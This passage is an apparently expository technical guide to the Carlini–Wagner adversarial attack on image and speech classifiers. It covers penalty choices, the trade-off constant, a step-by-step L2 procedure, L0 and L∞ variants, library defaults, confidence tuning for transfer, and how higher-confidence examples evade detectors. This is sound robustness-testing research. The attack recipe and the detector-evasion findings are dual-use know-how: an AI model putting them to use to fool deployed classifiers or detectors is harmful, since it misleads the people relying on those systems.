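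The logit difference $f_6$ does not have this problem. While the margin is negative, $f_6$ equals the margin with its sign reversed. Its gradient stays roughly constant because logits change almost linearly on the way to an adversarial example. Once the attack succeeds, $f_6$ is zero and only the distance is left to minimise.

Cross-entropy behaves in the opposite way after the attack succeeds. Its slope in the $f_1$ column is largest there, and $\log p_s$ has no lower limit, so the search can keep lowering the objective by moving further from the original input. Carlini and Wagner blame this for the very confident but very distant adversarial examples that cross-entropy produces.

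The good result for $f_5$ shows that the softmax is not harmful in itself. In the two-class case, $f_5$ is the cross-entropy of the attacker's target class, apart from a constant. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed that loss for any number of classes. While the network is confident in a class other than the target, the gradient is approximately the gradient of the current class's logit minus that of the target's, the same direction that the logit difference gives. The gradient shrinks once the network becomes uncertain and approaches zero when the network is confident in the target. A minimum-norm attack needs something close to this, a penalty that is strong before success and weak after it, so it makes sense that $f_5$ nearly matched $f_6$.

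On ordinary networks, the test gives little reason to prefer $f_6$ to $f_5$ or $f_7$. Under one of the other methods for keeping pixels in range, $f_7$ did better, with an average of 1.14 against 1.27. Defensive distillation provides a stronger reason to use logits. It made the logits of one network about 80 times larger, which flattened the softmax so much that computers rounded its gradient to zero, and the L-BFGS attack never succeeded. The attack no longer failed when Carlini and Wagner used L-BFGS with their logit-based penalty.

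The final attack uses the targeted form of $f_6$ and adds a confidence parameter κ, which lets the penalty keep falling until the margin reaches κ. Setting κ = 0 gives the function in the table.

### The trade-off constant

The linear example has an exact solution. Its margin is −1.2 + *w·δ* with *w* = (3, 1, 1, 1), so the attack with squared L2 distance and the logit difference becomes

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max(1.2 - w\cdot\delta,\; 0)$$

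While the margin is negative, the gradient of this objective is 2δ − *cw*. It is zero at δ = *cw*/2, where the margin equals −1.2 + 6*c*. With *c* = 0.1, the search settles at (0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) with a margin of −0.6, and the attack fails. With *c* = 0.2, it settles at (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

Raising *c* further changes nothing. Beyond the boundary the penalty is already zero, so the distance term pulls the perturbation back, and the minimum stays at (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) whether *c* is 0.2 or 2,000. (At that exact point the two classes tie, so a successful attack ends a hair further out.)

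This is an instance of a general result about penalties with a sharp bend at the boundary. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) explains that such a penalty recovers the solution of the constrained problem once its weight exceeds a threshold called the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the best objective value would rise if the constraint became stricter. Here, requiring a slightly higher margin would increase the smallest squared distance at a rate of 0.2 per logit, so the threshold is 0.2.

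Cross-entropy for the target has no sharp bend, and the choice of *c* matters even in this simple case. With *c* multiplying the loss, the search reaches the boundary at *c* = 0.4, where the perturbation has length 0.346 and the adversarial probability is 50%. At *c* = 1, the search goes past the boundary, the length increases to 0.56, and the probability rises to 68%.

In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) studied networks made of linear pieces. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the step sizes and the network, a successful L2 attack with the logit difference converges to a stationary point on the class boundary. A stationary point need not be the nearest point on the boundary, so the theorem does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. They also used the result to detect attacks. An attacked image lies so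 close to the boundary that a second attack moves it only slightly. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ranking images by the size of that second perturbation separated attacked from untouched images with a score of up to 99.73%, where guessing would score 50%.

In a real network, too large a *c* makes the result worse. The first steps then follow whichever direction lowers the penalty fastest, regardless of the distance. Because the boundary is curved, the search can reach a distant part of it and get stuck there. Carlini and Wagner tried values of *c* from 0.01 to 1,000,000 with the softmax difference $f_2$. The attack rarely succeeded when *c* was below 1. The distance was stable for *c* between 1 and 100, then grew until it levelled off at a *c* of about 1,000.

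Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend the smallest *c* for which the attack succeeds. This choice gave a distance within 5% of that at the best *c* in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. These figures compare it with the best result that any *c* produced, so they don't measure how far that result is from the true minimum.

The smallest working value of *c* also varies widely between images. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST with nine search steps, the best constants ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed larger constants. Because a value taken from another image or paper is a poor guide, the attack has to search for *c* separately on each image. The L2 version uses binary search. The L0 and L∞ versions start from a very low value and double it until the attack succeeds.

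The search over *c* also compensates for differences in logit scale. If a network's logits are multiplied by 100, dividing *c* by 100 gives the same objective, provided the search goes that low. A fixed-budget attack that uses the logit difference as its loss has no *c* to adjust. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that this loss can fail severely on models with exceptionally large logits.

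One remedy is to divide the logit difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the ratio is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0.67, and multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) found that a loss of this kind performed best on average in a fixed-budget attack. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) adopted a version of it for a minimum-norm attack because extreme scaling of the logits can cause gradient masking.

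### A chosen transcription instead of a class

The same objective can be used when the output is not a class, as long as the attacker can find a suitable *f*. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied it to DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, to make a recording that sounded almost unchanged but would be transcribed as a phrase they chose.

DeepSpeech divides each second of audio into 50 frames. For every frame it gives a probability to each letter, to the space and to a blank symbol. A decoder then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks, so the frames a, a, b, blank, blank, b become "abb". Many sequences of frames produce the same phrase, and the number of possible phrases grows exponentially with length. A phrase therefore has no logit of its own from which to compute a margin.

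Carlini and Wagner first replaced *f* with the CTC loss used to train the network. This loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all frame sequences that produce the target phrase. They minimised the squared L2 size of the perturbation plus *c* times this loss, with a cap on the loudest change to the recording. After each success they lowered the cap and tried again, until they could find no solution.

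The CTC loss meets only half of the condition on *f*. A loss of zero guarantees the target phrase, but the network can also produce that phrase with a loss well above zero. In one example they plotted, the transcription already matched the target when the loss fell below 10. The search can therefore keep raising the phrase's probability when it could be reducing the perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases for each, and counted an attack as successful only if every character matched. All the attacks succeeded. The average distortion was −31 decibels relative to the recording, so the largest change was about 3% of the recording's peak. In 95% of cases, the distortion was between −15 and −45 decibels, and each additional character in the target phrase added about 0.1 decibels. Generating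 one example took about an hour on a single graphics card.

Next they adapted the logit difference. If the network already hears "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the CTC loss still rewards making the A more like an A, although only the X needs to change. A separate penalty for each frame avoids this, because it becomes zero as soon as the desired character leads. (The printed formula has its two terms the wrong way round and would penalise success, but the explanation beside it is clear.)

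This version requires an alignment that assigns a character to each frame. Carlini and Wagner took the alignment from a successful CTC attack and started the second search from the adversarial recording it produced. They also gave each frame its own constant $c_i$, since a single $c$ large enough for the hardest character would be needlessly large for the others.

The average distortion fell from −31 to −38 decibels, or from about 3% of the recording's peak to just over 1%. However, these examples reliably fool only a decoder that picks the most likely symbol in every frame. A decoder that weighs several candidate sequences often produced something close to the target phrase, but not an exact match.

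The difficulty of other targets varied a great deal:

| Task | Average distortion |
|---|---|
| Make speech transcribe as nothing | below −45 dB |
| Make classical music transcribe as a chosen phrase | −20 dB |
| Produce 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output | −18 dB |

A single fast gradient step did not produce chosen phrases. It lowered the CTC loss quickly at first, but the loss levelled off far from the target, which Carlini and Wagner attribute to the strong nonlinearity of the audio processing and the network. Their own examples worked only when they fed the file directly to DeepSpeech, and failed when played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

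## Running the attack step by step

To run the L2 attack, the attacker needs an image *x* on the 0-to-1 scale, a target class *t* and a model that returns its logits. The attack has two nested loops. The inner loop holds the trade-off constant *c* fixed and minimises the squared distance plus *c* times the penalty. The outer loop changes *c* and runs the inner loop again.

1. Replace the pixel values with a new variable *w*, starting at $w_0=\text{artanh}(2x-1)$. Every *w* gives a valid image $x'=\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w+1)$.
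2. Choose a small first value of *c*, such as 0.001.
3. Set *w* to $w_0$ and clear the optimiser's memory.
4. Compute *x′*, its logits and the objective $\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t,\,-\kappa)$, then update *w* with Adam.
5. If the model assigns *x′* to class *t*, and *x′* is closer to *x* than any earlier success, save it. Return to step 4 until the iteration limit.
6. Lower *c* if any *x′* succeeded at this value and raise it if none did. Return to step 3 until the planned number of values is used up.
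7. Repeat the search from random points near *x*, and keep the closest success overall.
8. Round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255, classify the rounded image, and repair it if it no longer fools the model.

The attack takes logits, but it is easy to pass it probabilities by mistake. Carlini (2016) specifies a prediction function without the softmax in *nn robust attacks*, the code that accompanies the paper. Its L0 attack (*l0_attack.py*, Carlini, 2016) stops with an error if the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one. But the usage example in Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* (2019) attacks a network that ends in a softmax. The attack then minimises a difference of probabilities, a penalty that failed on more than a fifth of instances when Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate penalties.

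### Keeping pixel values valid

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1 without reaching either, so step 1 lets the optimiser change *w* freely. A pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to *w* = 1.10. Raising *w* to 3 increases the pixel value to 0.998, and no value of *w* takes it past 1.

Carlini and Wagner tested two alternatives. One is projection, which clips the pixel values after every update. It suits plain gradient descent, but Adam bases each step on a running average of past gradients, and clipping changes the pixels without changing that average. The other puts the clipping inside the penalty, which becomes *f*(clip(*x* + δ)). This doesn't interfere with the optimiser, but a pixel value of 1.3 has the same effect on the network as a value of 1. The penalty's gradient with respect to that pixel is therefore zero, so it cannot guide descent towards a lower value that would help.

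Their averages on MNIST, with the logit difference as the penalty, were:

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh substitution | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Projection after each update | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the penalty | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |

Projection did as well as tanh despite the objection to it, and clipping inside the penalty was 12% to 24% worse than tanh. (Most of these averages are close to the squares of the MNIST distances elsewhere in the paper. If they are squared distances, the differences in distance are about half as large.)

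With this substitution, a pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite *w*, so Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, shrinks the range very slightly before converting. Even so, a small change in *w* moves a black pixel about a million times less than a mid-grey one. Adam partly compensates by scaling each variable's step to the recent size of its gradients, but black and white pixels can still respond slowly at first. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, omits the shrinking. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 then has a gradient of zero and never changes, so the attack can't alter most of an MNIST image.

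### The inner loop

Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam, and all three found solutions of the same quality. They chose Adam because it converged much faster. They allowed 10,000 iterations for each *c*, although Adam had come within 95% of the optimum after 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases.

The search should continue after its first success. Adam's early updates move every variable by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so they resemble the sign steps of the fast gradient methods. In the linear example with four values at 0.5, a starting margin of −1.2 and the gradient (3, 1, 1, 1), Adam with *c* = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01 crosses the boundary after about 45 updates, when all four values have risen by about 0.2. That perturbation has an L2 length of 0.40, while the shortest one, (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), has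 a length of 0.346. Adam needs further updates to shift more of the change to the first value.

By default, Huawei's code returns its results as soon as the attack has succeeded once on every image in the batch. Its distances therefore estimate the smallest perturbation only if the tester turns this option off.

A safer way to save time is to stop the search when the objective stops improving. Carlini's code has an option that checks the objective after every 10% of the iterations and ends the inner loop if it has fallen by less than 0.01%. Foolbox, another attack library, turns on an option with the same name, but according to its documentation, that option stops the inner search at the first adversarial example. This would cause the problem just described, so a tester should check what the installed version does.

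### The search over c

Carlini's code multiplies *c* by 10 until the attack succeeds. From then on, it tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. For each new *c*, the code restarts the attack from the original image and resets Adam's state.

In the linear example, any *c* above 0.2 works. Starting from 0.01, and assuming that every inner loop reaches its minimum, nine values give:

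| *c* | Result | Final margin | Interval left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | fails | −1.14 | above 0.01 |
| 0.1 | fails | −0.60 | above 0.1 |
| 1 | succeeds | just above 0 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 0.55 | succeeds | just above 0 | 0.1 to 0.55 |
| 0.325 | succeeds | just above 0 | 0.1 to 0.325 |
| 0.2125 | succeeds | just above 0 | 0.1 to 0.2125 |
| 0.156 | fails | −0.26 | 0.156 to 0.2125 |
| 0.184 | fails | −0.09 | 0.184 to 0.2125 |
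| 0.198 | fails | −0.01 | 0.198 to 0.2125 |

The smallest working *c* is 0.2125, about 6% above the threshold. The last six rows show no improvement here, because every working *c* gives the same perturbation when the boundary is flat. On a real network, a smaller *c* usually gives a closer example, though not always. The code therefore saves the closest successful example from any *c*, not just the one from the smallest *c* that worked.

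The binary search also assumes that if one value of *c* works, every larger value will too. This may not hold for a real network, and if the inner loop stops too early, the search can treat a workable *c* as a failure. It then moves to larger values and never tries the ones below that *c*.

### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner also start it from random points. They draw these uniformly from a ball centred on the original image, with radius *r* equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. For an MNIST image, which has 784 values, more than 99.9% of the points are farther than 0.99*r* from the centre, so almost every restart begins about as far away as the best example. The attacker must clip each starting point to the valid range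 before converting it to *w*.

Each restart takes as much computation as another search of the same length. *l2_attack.py* implements neither restarts nor rounding, so a tester who wants them has to add them.

Rounding is necessary because an image file stores whole levels from 0 to 255, while the optimiser works with continuous values. How much it matters depends on the size of the perturbation. If an attack spread its L2 distance evenly over all the values of an image, then at Carlini and Wagner's average distances each value would change by:

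| Dataset and target | Average L2 distance | Even change per value, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 1.36 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Rounding hardly affects a change of 12 levels, but it would erase a uniform change of 0.16 levels. Rounding is therefore rarely a problem for a fast gradient step with ε = 0.1, which moves each value by about 25 levels.

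If rounding undoes the attack, Carlini and Wagner search greedily among images with whole-number pixel levels, changing one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. This search never failed in their experiments. Setting the confidence parameter κ slightly above zero also helps, because it leaves some margin for rounding error.

Implementations handle failed attacks differently. When Carlini's L2 code finds no adversarial example, it returns a uniform grey image, which the model may well misclassify. Torchattacks returns the original image, which looks like a success at distance zero if the model already misclassified it. As a final check, a tester should therefore recompute the saved image's label and its distance from the original, and set aside images the model misclassified before the attack.

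### The L0 version: freezing pixels

The number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the L2 attack to find out which pixels they can do without:

1. Run the L2 attack, allowing changes only to pixels that are not frozen.
2. Estimate each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient of the penalty with respect to it.
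3. Restore the pixel that contributes least to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat from the previous solution until the L2 attack fails, then return the last success.

In the linear example, the L2 attack first finds (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The first value contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the margin and the others contribute 0.1 each, so the attack freezes one of those three pixels. Repeating this step gives (0.327, 0.109, 0.109, 0), (0.36, 0.12, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0, 0). Freezing the only remaining pixel makes success impossible, so the answer is one changed pixel.

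The printed selection rule has a sign error. It freezes the pixel with the smallest $g_i\delta_i$, where *g* is the gradient of the penalty. A useful change lowers the penalty, which makes $g_i\delta_i$ negative, so the rule taken literally freezes the most useful pixel. In the example, the attack would freeze the first value and find (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). It would fail after freezing a second value, because the remaining two can each rise by only 0.5 and so cannot add 1.2 to the margin. It would therefore return a solution that changes three pixels. Carlini's code avoids the problem by multiplying absolute values.

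The code also freezes several pixels per round to save time, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number of pixels that changed. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image changed, the limit is nine in the first round. It falls to one once eleven or fewer changed pixels remain. The code starts *c* at 0.001 and doubles it after each failure, stopping at 2,000,000.

Carlini and Wagner found that the simpler method of ranking pixels only by how much they changed increased the number of changed pixels by a factor of 1.5. Their procedure is still greedy, so a different order of freezing might leave fewer changed pixels. An earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding the ones that appear most useful.

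### The L∞ version: a shrinking threshold

The L∞ norm has a gradient almost everywhere, but only the largest change contributes to it. Suppose one value has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. Minimising the norm reduces the first change but not the second, which the penalty can increase. After one update the second change may be the larger, and the search can alternate between the two indefinitely without reducing both. Carlini and Wagner got very poor results this way, and the L∞ attack from Baidu (2019) still uses a gradient that acts only on the largest change.

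Their solution penalises every change above a threshold τ:

$$\text{minimise } c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\sum_i\left(|\delta_i|-\tau\right)^+$$

The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack succeeds with every change below τ, the attacker multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the solution just found. Otherwise the search ends. For each τ, the attacker doubles *c* from a very low value until the attack works.

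The formula in the paper has $\delta_i$ where it needs $|\delta_i|$, and so does the condition for reducing τ. Without the absolute value, lowering a pixel adds no penalty. If the first weight in the linear example were −3, the search could cross the boundary by lowering the first value by just over 0.4, even though the smallest possible L∞ distance would still be 0.2. Reducing τ would not penalise the larger change, however far τ fell.

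With the correct formula, the threshold τ in the original linear example falls to 0.206 after 15 reductions. The next threshold, 0.185, is too small for the perturbation to reach the boundary, so the search returns a distance between 0.2 and 0.206. A reduction factor closer to 1 would give a more precise answer but take more rounds. On CIFAR-10, where the attack's average distance for random targets was 0.013, τ needs about 41 reductions to fall from 1 to that level. Starting each round from the previous solution keeps it short, and Carlini and Wagner report that the whole procedure takes about as long as the L2 attack from a single starting point.

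Implementations mostly keep the factor of 0.9 but differ in how long they search. Villalba's (2020) *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf* allows 10,000 iterations and starts *c* at 0.001. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox allows ten iterations, starts *c* at 0.00001 and stops searching if *c* exceeds 20.

### Default settings and cost

The L2 defaults differ even more. The table includes ARES, another attack library, and gives the maximum number of updates for one image, one target and one starting point.

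| Implementation | Values of *c* | Updates per value | Learning rate | First *c* | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| Baidu | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Huawei | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 800 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
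| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 0.01 | 1 | 50 |

Two people who both report using "the Carlini–Wagner attack with default settings" may have run searches that differ in length by a factor of 1,800.

Each update normally takes one forward pass through the network to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The success check reuses the logits, so it needs no extra pass. A full run with Carlini's defaults takes 90,000 forward and 90,000 backward passes per image, compared with ten of each for a ten-step fast gradient attack. Attacking all nine wrong classes of an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image takes 810,000 of each, and every full-length restart adds the same number again. Each search in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of penalties took 200,000 of each.

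Two implementations need more passes than this count. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox adds a line search that tries halving and doubling the step up to five times each, and every trial needs another forward pass. Huawei's code computes a gradient for every class at each update but uses only two. Its 5,000 updates can take 50,000 backward passes with ten classes and five million with 1,000 classes.

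Processing images in batches uses the hardware much more efficiently, although each image still needs the same number of passes. Carlini and Wagner's implementation ran 10 to 100 times faster when it processed hundreds of L2 attacks at once on a graphics processor. None of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image on 2016 hardware. That is fast enough for a test, but Rony and colleagues consider the number of iterations impractical for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples throughout.

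### Signs of a poor search

The number of iterations and the learning rate matter most, and they should be chosen together. A short search needs a high learning rate to make enough progress, but a high learning rate gives less accurate results. The first value of *c* matters little if the search tries many values, but it can matter a great deal if the search tries only a few. ARES's defaults start *c* at 0.01 and multiply it by ten for at most four attempts, so *c* never exceeds 10, and an image that needs a larger value would look robust. Torchattacks keeps *c* at 1, so it fails on images that need a larger value and can return needlessly large perturbations for images that need a much smaller one.

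Running too few iterations can make a model look robust. With a learning rate of 0.01, ten Adam updates raise each value in the linear example by only about 0.05, and the margin reaches about −0.9. Raising *c* makes almost no difference, because the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient. The search then keeps multiplying *c* by ten without finding an adversarial example, although the shortest successful perturbation has length 0.346. Other signs of too few iterations are an objective that is still falling at the last iteration and distances that shrink when the tester allows more iterations.

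Failing to reach the target at all on an undefended network is suspicious, because the L2 attack sets no limit on distance. Carlini and Wagner reached every target they tried on all three datasets.

If the learning rate is too high, the objective rises and falls sharply instead of settling. At a rate of 0.2, the first success in the linear example comes at the third update, with a perturbation length of about 0.53 and a margin of about 0.4. Later updates may bring the perturbation closer to the boundary, but each one can move a mid-grey pixel by about 25 levels, so the search tends to jump back and forth across it. With κ = 0, the saved examples should have margins barely above zero, so large margins mean that the search has not settled on the boundary.

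A tester can check the settings by rerunning the attack on a small sample of images, first with ten times as many iterations, then with the same increase and a lower learning rate. If either run finds clearly smaller distances, the original settings were too weak for the full test.

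## Setting the confidence of the error

In the Carlini–Wagner attack, κ sets the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed that of its strongest rival. The penalty equals the negative of this margin until the margin reaches κ, and is constant from there on, so only the distance term still has an effect. With κ = 0, the search stops increasing the margin as soon as the target class takes the lead, while with κ = 5 it continues until the lead is 5. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main attacks and described control over confidence as a side benefit of this penalty.

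The parameter κ is a difference between two logits, not a probability, so setting it to 0.9 does not ask for 90% confidence.

### From margin to probability

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_t}$ gives the adversarial probability as

$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\neq t}e^{z_i-z_t}}$$

Suppose there are *K* classes and the margin is *m*. The strongest rival adds exactly $e^{-m}$ to the sum. Each of the remaining *K* − 2 classes adds something between 0 and $e^{-m}$, so

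$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}}\;\le\; p_t\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The probability is lowest when all the rivals are tied, and highest when one rival holds all the probability that the target doesn't.

| Margin | Lowest probability, 10 classes | Lowest probability, 1,000 classes | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% | 73% |
| 5 | 94% | 13% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 96% | 99.995% |

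To guarantee a probability *p*, an attacker can solve the lower bound for the margin, which gives $m=\ln\big((K-1)\,p/(1-p)\big)$ for $K$ classes. Guaranteeing 90% requires a margin of about 4.4 with ten classes and 9.1 with 1,000. If only one other class has non-negligible probability, a margin of 2.2 is enough for any number of classes.

Some experimental results are close to the upper bound. In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), κ values of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 produced examples with confidence from about 50% to over 90%. A confidence near 50% at κ = 0 means that one other class, probably the original, had nearly all the remaining probability.

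At large margins, the probability barely changes as the margin grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability from a two-class model rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) show three altered versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. A ResNet-50 labelled all three "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their logits differed vastly. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 40 on 1,000 images, the probability reached 100% after a few iterations while the logits kept rising. A tester who raises κ should therefore record the margin as well as the probability.

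### The price in distance

In the linear example, the margin starts at −1.2 and has the gradient (3, 1, 1, 1), and all four values start at 0.5. To reach a margin of κ, the perturbation must add 1.2 + κ. If pixel values had no limits, the shortest such perturbation would have length (1.2 + κ)/√12, which is 0.346 for κ = 0 and 0.635 for κ = 1. But for κ = 1, the first value would have to rise by 0.55, and it can rise by only 0.5. The other three values must rise more to make up the difference, so the true minimum is slightly longer, at 0.643.

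| κ | Shortest valid perturbation | L2 length | Adversarial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.346 | 50% |
| 0.5 | (0.425, 0.142, 0.142, 0.142) | 0.491 | 62% |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.233, 0.233, 0.233) | 0.643 | 73% |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.854 | 82% |
| 1.8 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 86% |

No valid image gives a margin above 1.8, so a search with κ = 2 can fool the model but can never reach κ.

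When κ is raised, the code should also count an image as a success only if its margin has reached κ. With κ = 1 and a trade-off constant *c* of 0.3, for example, the search settles at (0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), where the margin is only 0.6. If the code accepted any image that the model assigns to the target class, it would save this one, lower *c*, and keep saving images closer to the original, with smaller margins, until it was back near the boundary. κ would then have almost no effect on the result.

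Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, found that a standard implementation did not always reach the chosen confidence κ, depending on the number of iterations and other settings. They required the Carlini–Wagner attack and several fast gradient attacks to reach κ, and counted any run that fell short as a failure.

### One κ on two models

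The same κ guarantees the same minimum probability on any two models with the same number of classes. But if the models' logits differ in scale, it does not move the input equally far past the decision boundary.

Multiplying every logit in the linear example by ten leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, but the margin now starts at −12 and its gradient is (30, 10, 10, 10). Reaching κ = 1 takes a perturbation of length 0.375, which is 8% more than reaching the boundary, compared with 86% more on the original classifier. The probability is 73% in both cases, so at a fixed κ the rescaled model looks much easier to fool with confidence, although its boundary has not moved.

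The scale of the logits can differ greatly between networks. Defensive distillation made one network's logits about 80 times larger, so κ = 20 on that network corresponds to about 0.25 on the original. Li and colleagues trained several networks to detect median filtering in images, and used margins of up to 13 on one and up to 100 on another because their logits differed so much. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that typical logits vary between classes of the same model. A sensible choice of κ is therefore based on the model's margins on unaltered images.

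### Transfer to another model

An adversarial example for one model often fools another, and does so more often when the first model misclassifies it with high confidence. Two models trained for the same task have similar but not identical decision boundaries, so an image just past the first model's boundary may still be on the correct side of the second's. An image further past the first boundary is more likely to be past the second as well.

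Carlini and Wagner tested how κ affects transfer on MNIST by training two models, each on half of the training data. They attacked one with κ between 0 and 40 and ran the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The share that transferred rose linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the second model was defensively distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled model's larger logits can't explain this difference directly, since the attack measured κ on the undefended model. Distillation made transfer harder, but an attacker could overcome this by raising κ.

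Li and colleagues measured what transfer costs. Their networks were two-class detectors of manipulated images, and the attacker wanted a filtered image to pass as an original. Using the Carlini–Wagner attack on 500 images, they made examples on one network (VGGnet) and tested them on another (BSnet):

| Required margin | Share that transferred | Image quality (PSNR) | Approximate typical change per pixel, in levels of 255 |
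|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 69.1 dB | 0.09 |
| 12 | 50.6% | 54.6 dB | 0.5 |
| 12.5 | 70.1% | 51.5 dB | 0.7 |
| 13 | 91.2% | 48.1 dB | 1.0 |

PSNR measures similarity to the original on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 20 decibels means that the root-mean-square change has grown tenfold. Making the perturbation about 11 times larger raised the transfer rate from 8% to 91%, though the change was still only roughly one level per pixel. The last increase in margin, from 12 to 13, doubled the perturbation on this network.

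Higher confidence did not always improve transfer. In a test on detectors of resized images, the transfer rate fell from 85.2% at a margin of 80 to 80.4% at 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had moved so far that they crossed the second network's boundary twice and were classified correctly again. For one pair of networks, transfer never rose much above 20% at an acceptable image quality. A failed transfer test at one high value of κ is therefore weak evidence that the second model is robust.

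### Detectors and confident errors

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a study of ten such detectors, calls examples made with κ = 0 "low-confidence" and those made with a larger κ "high-confidence". Low-confidence examples lie almost exactly on a class boundary, where few ordinary images do, so a detector can learn to recognise that position, which has little to do with being adversarial.

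The same oddity makes low-confidence examples easy to undo. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) attacked networks with examples as close as possible to the originals, which reduced accuracy to zero. They then added noise to the attacked images, compressed them or reduced their colour depth. Accuracy recovered to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, and the amount of distortion mattered more than its type. The defence failed when the attacker used larger perturbations to produce more confident errors, because noise strong enough to undo the attack also made the networks misclassify ordinary images.

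The clearest test of detectors comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*. They compared four detectors on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. One of them, KD+BU, was already weak against the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, so the scores below cover only the other three:

- LID estimates how an input's neighbours are spread around it in the network's inner layers.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the inner features lie from those typical of each class.
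- ML-LOO, their own method, masks parts of the input one at a time and measures how unevenly the output and the inner neurons respond.

They used the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0, with κ = 50, and with a mixture in which each image got a random odd κ from 1 to 29. They chose that range to make the adversarial images' confidence comparable with that of ordinary images. The scores below are the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

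| Detector | Trained and tested on the ordinary attack | Trained on the mixture, tested on κ = 0 | Trained and tested on the mixture | Trained on the mixture, tested on κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.990 | 0.445 | 0.649 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.962 | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.966 |
| ML-LOO | 0.995 | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.988 |

When set to flag 5% of ordinary images, LID caught 98% of the ordinary attack's examples but only 6% of the mixture. The detectors in the last three columns had trained on mixed examples, so unfamiliarity can't explain the drop. LID and the Mahalanobis detector seem to have relied mostly on abnormal confidence, which the mixture removed. Examples with κ = 50 were easy to detect again, perhaps because their confidence was abnormal in the other direction.

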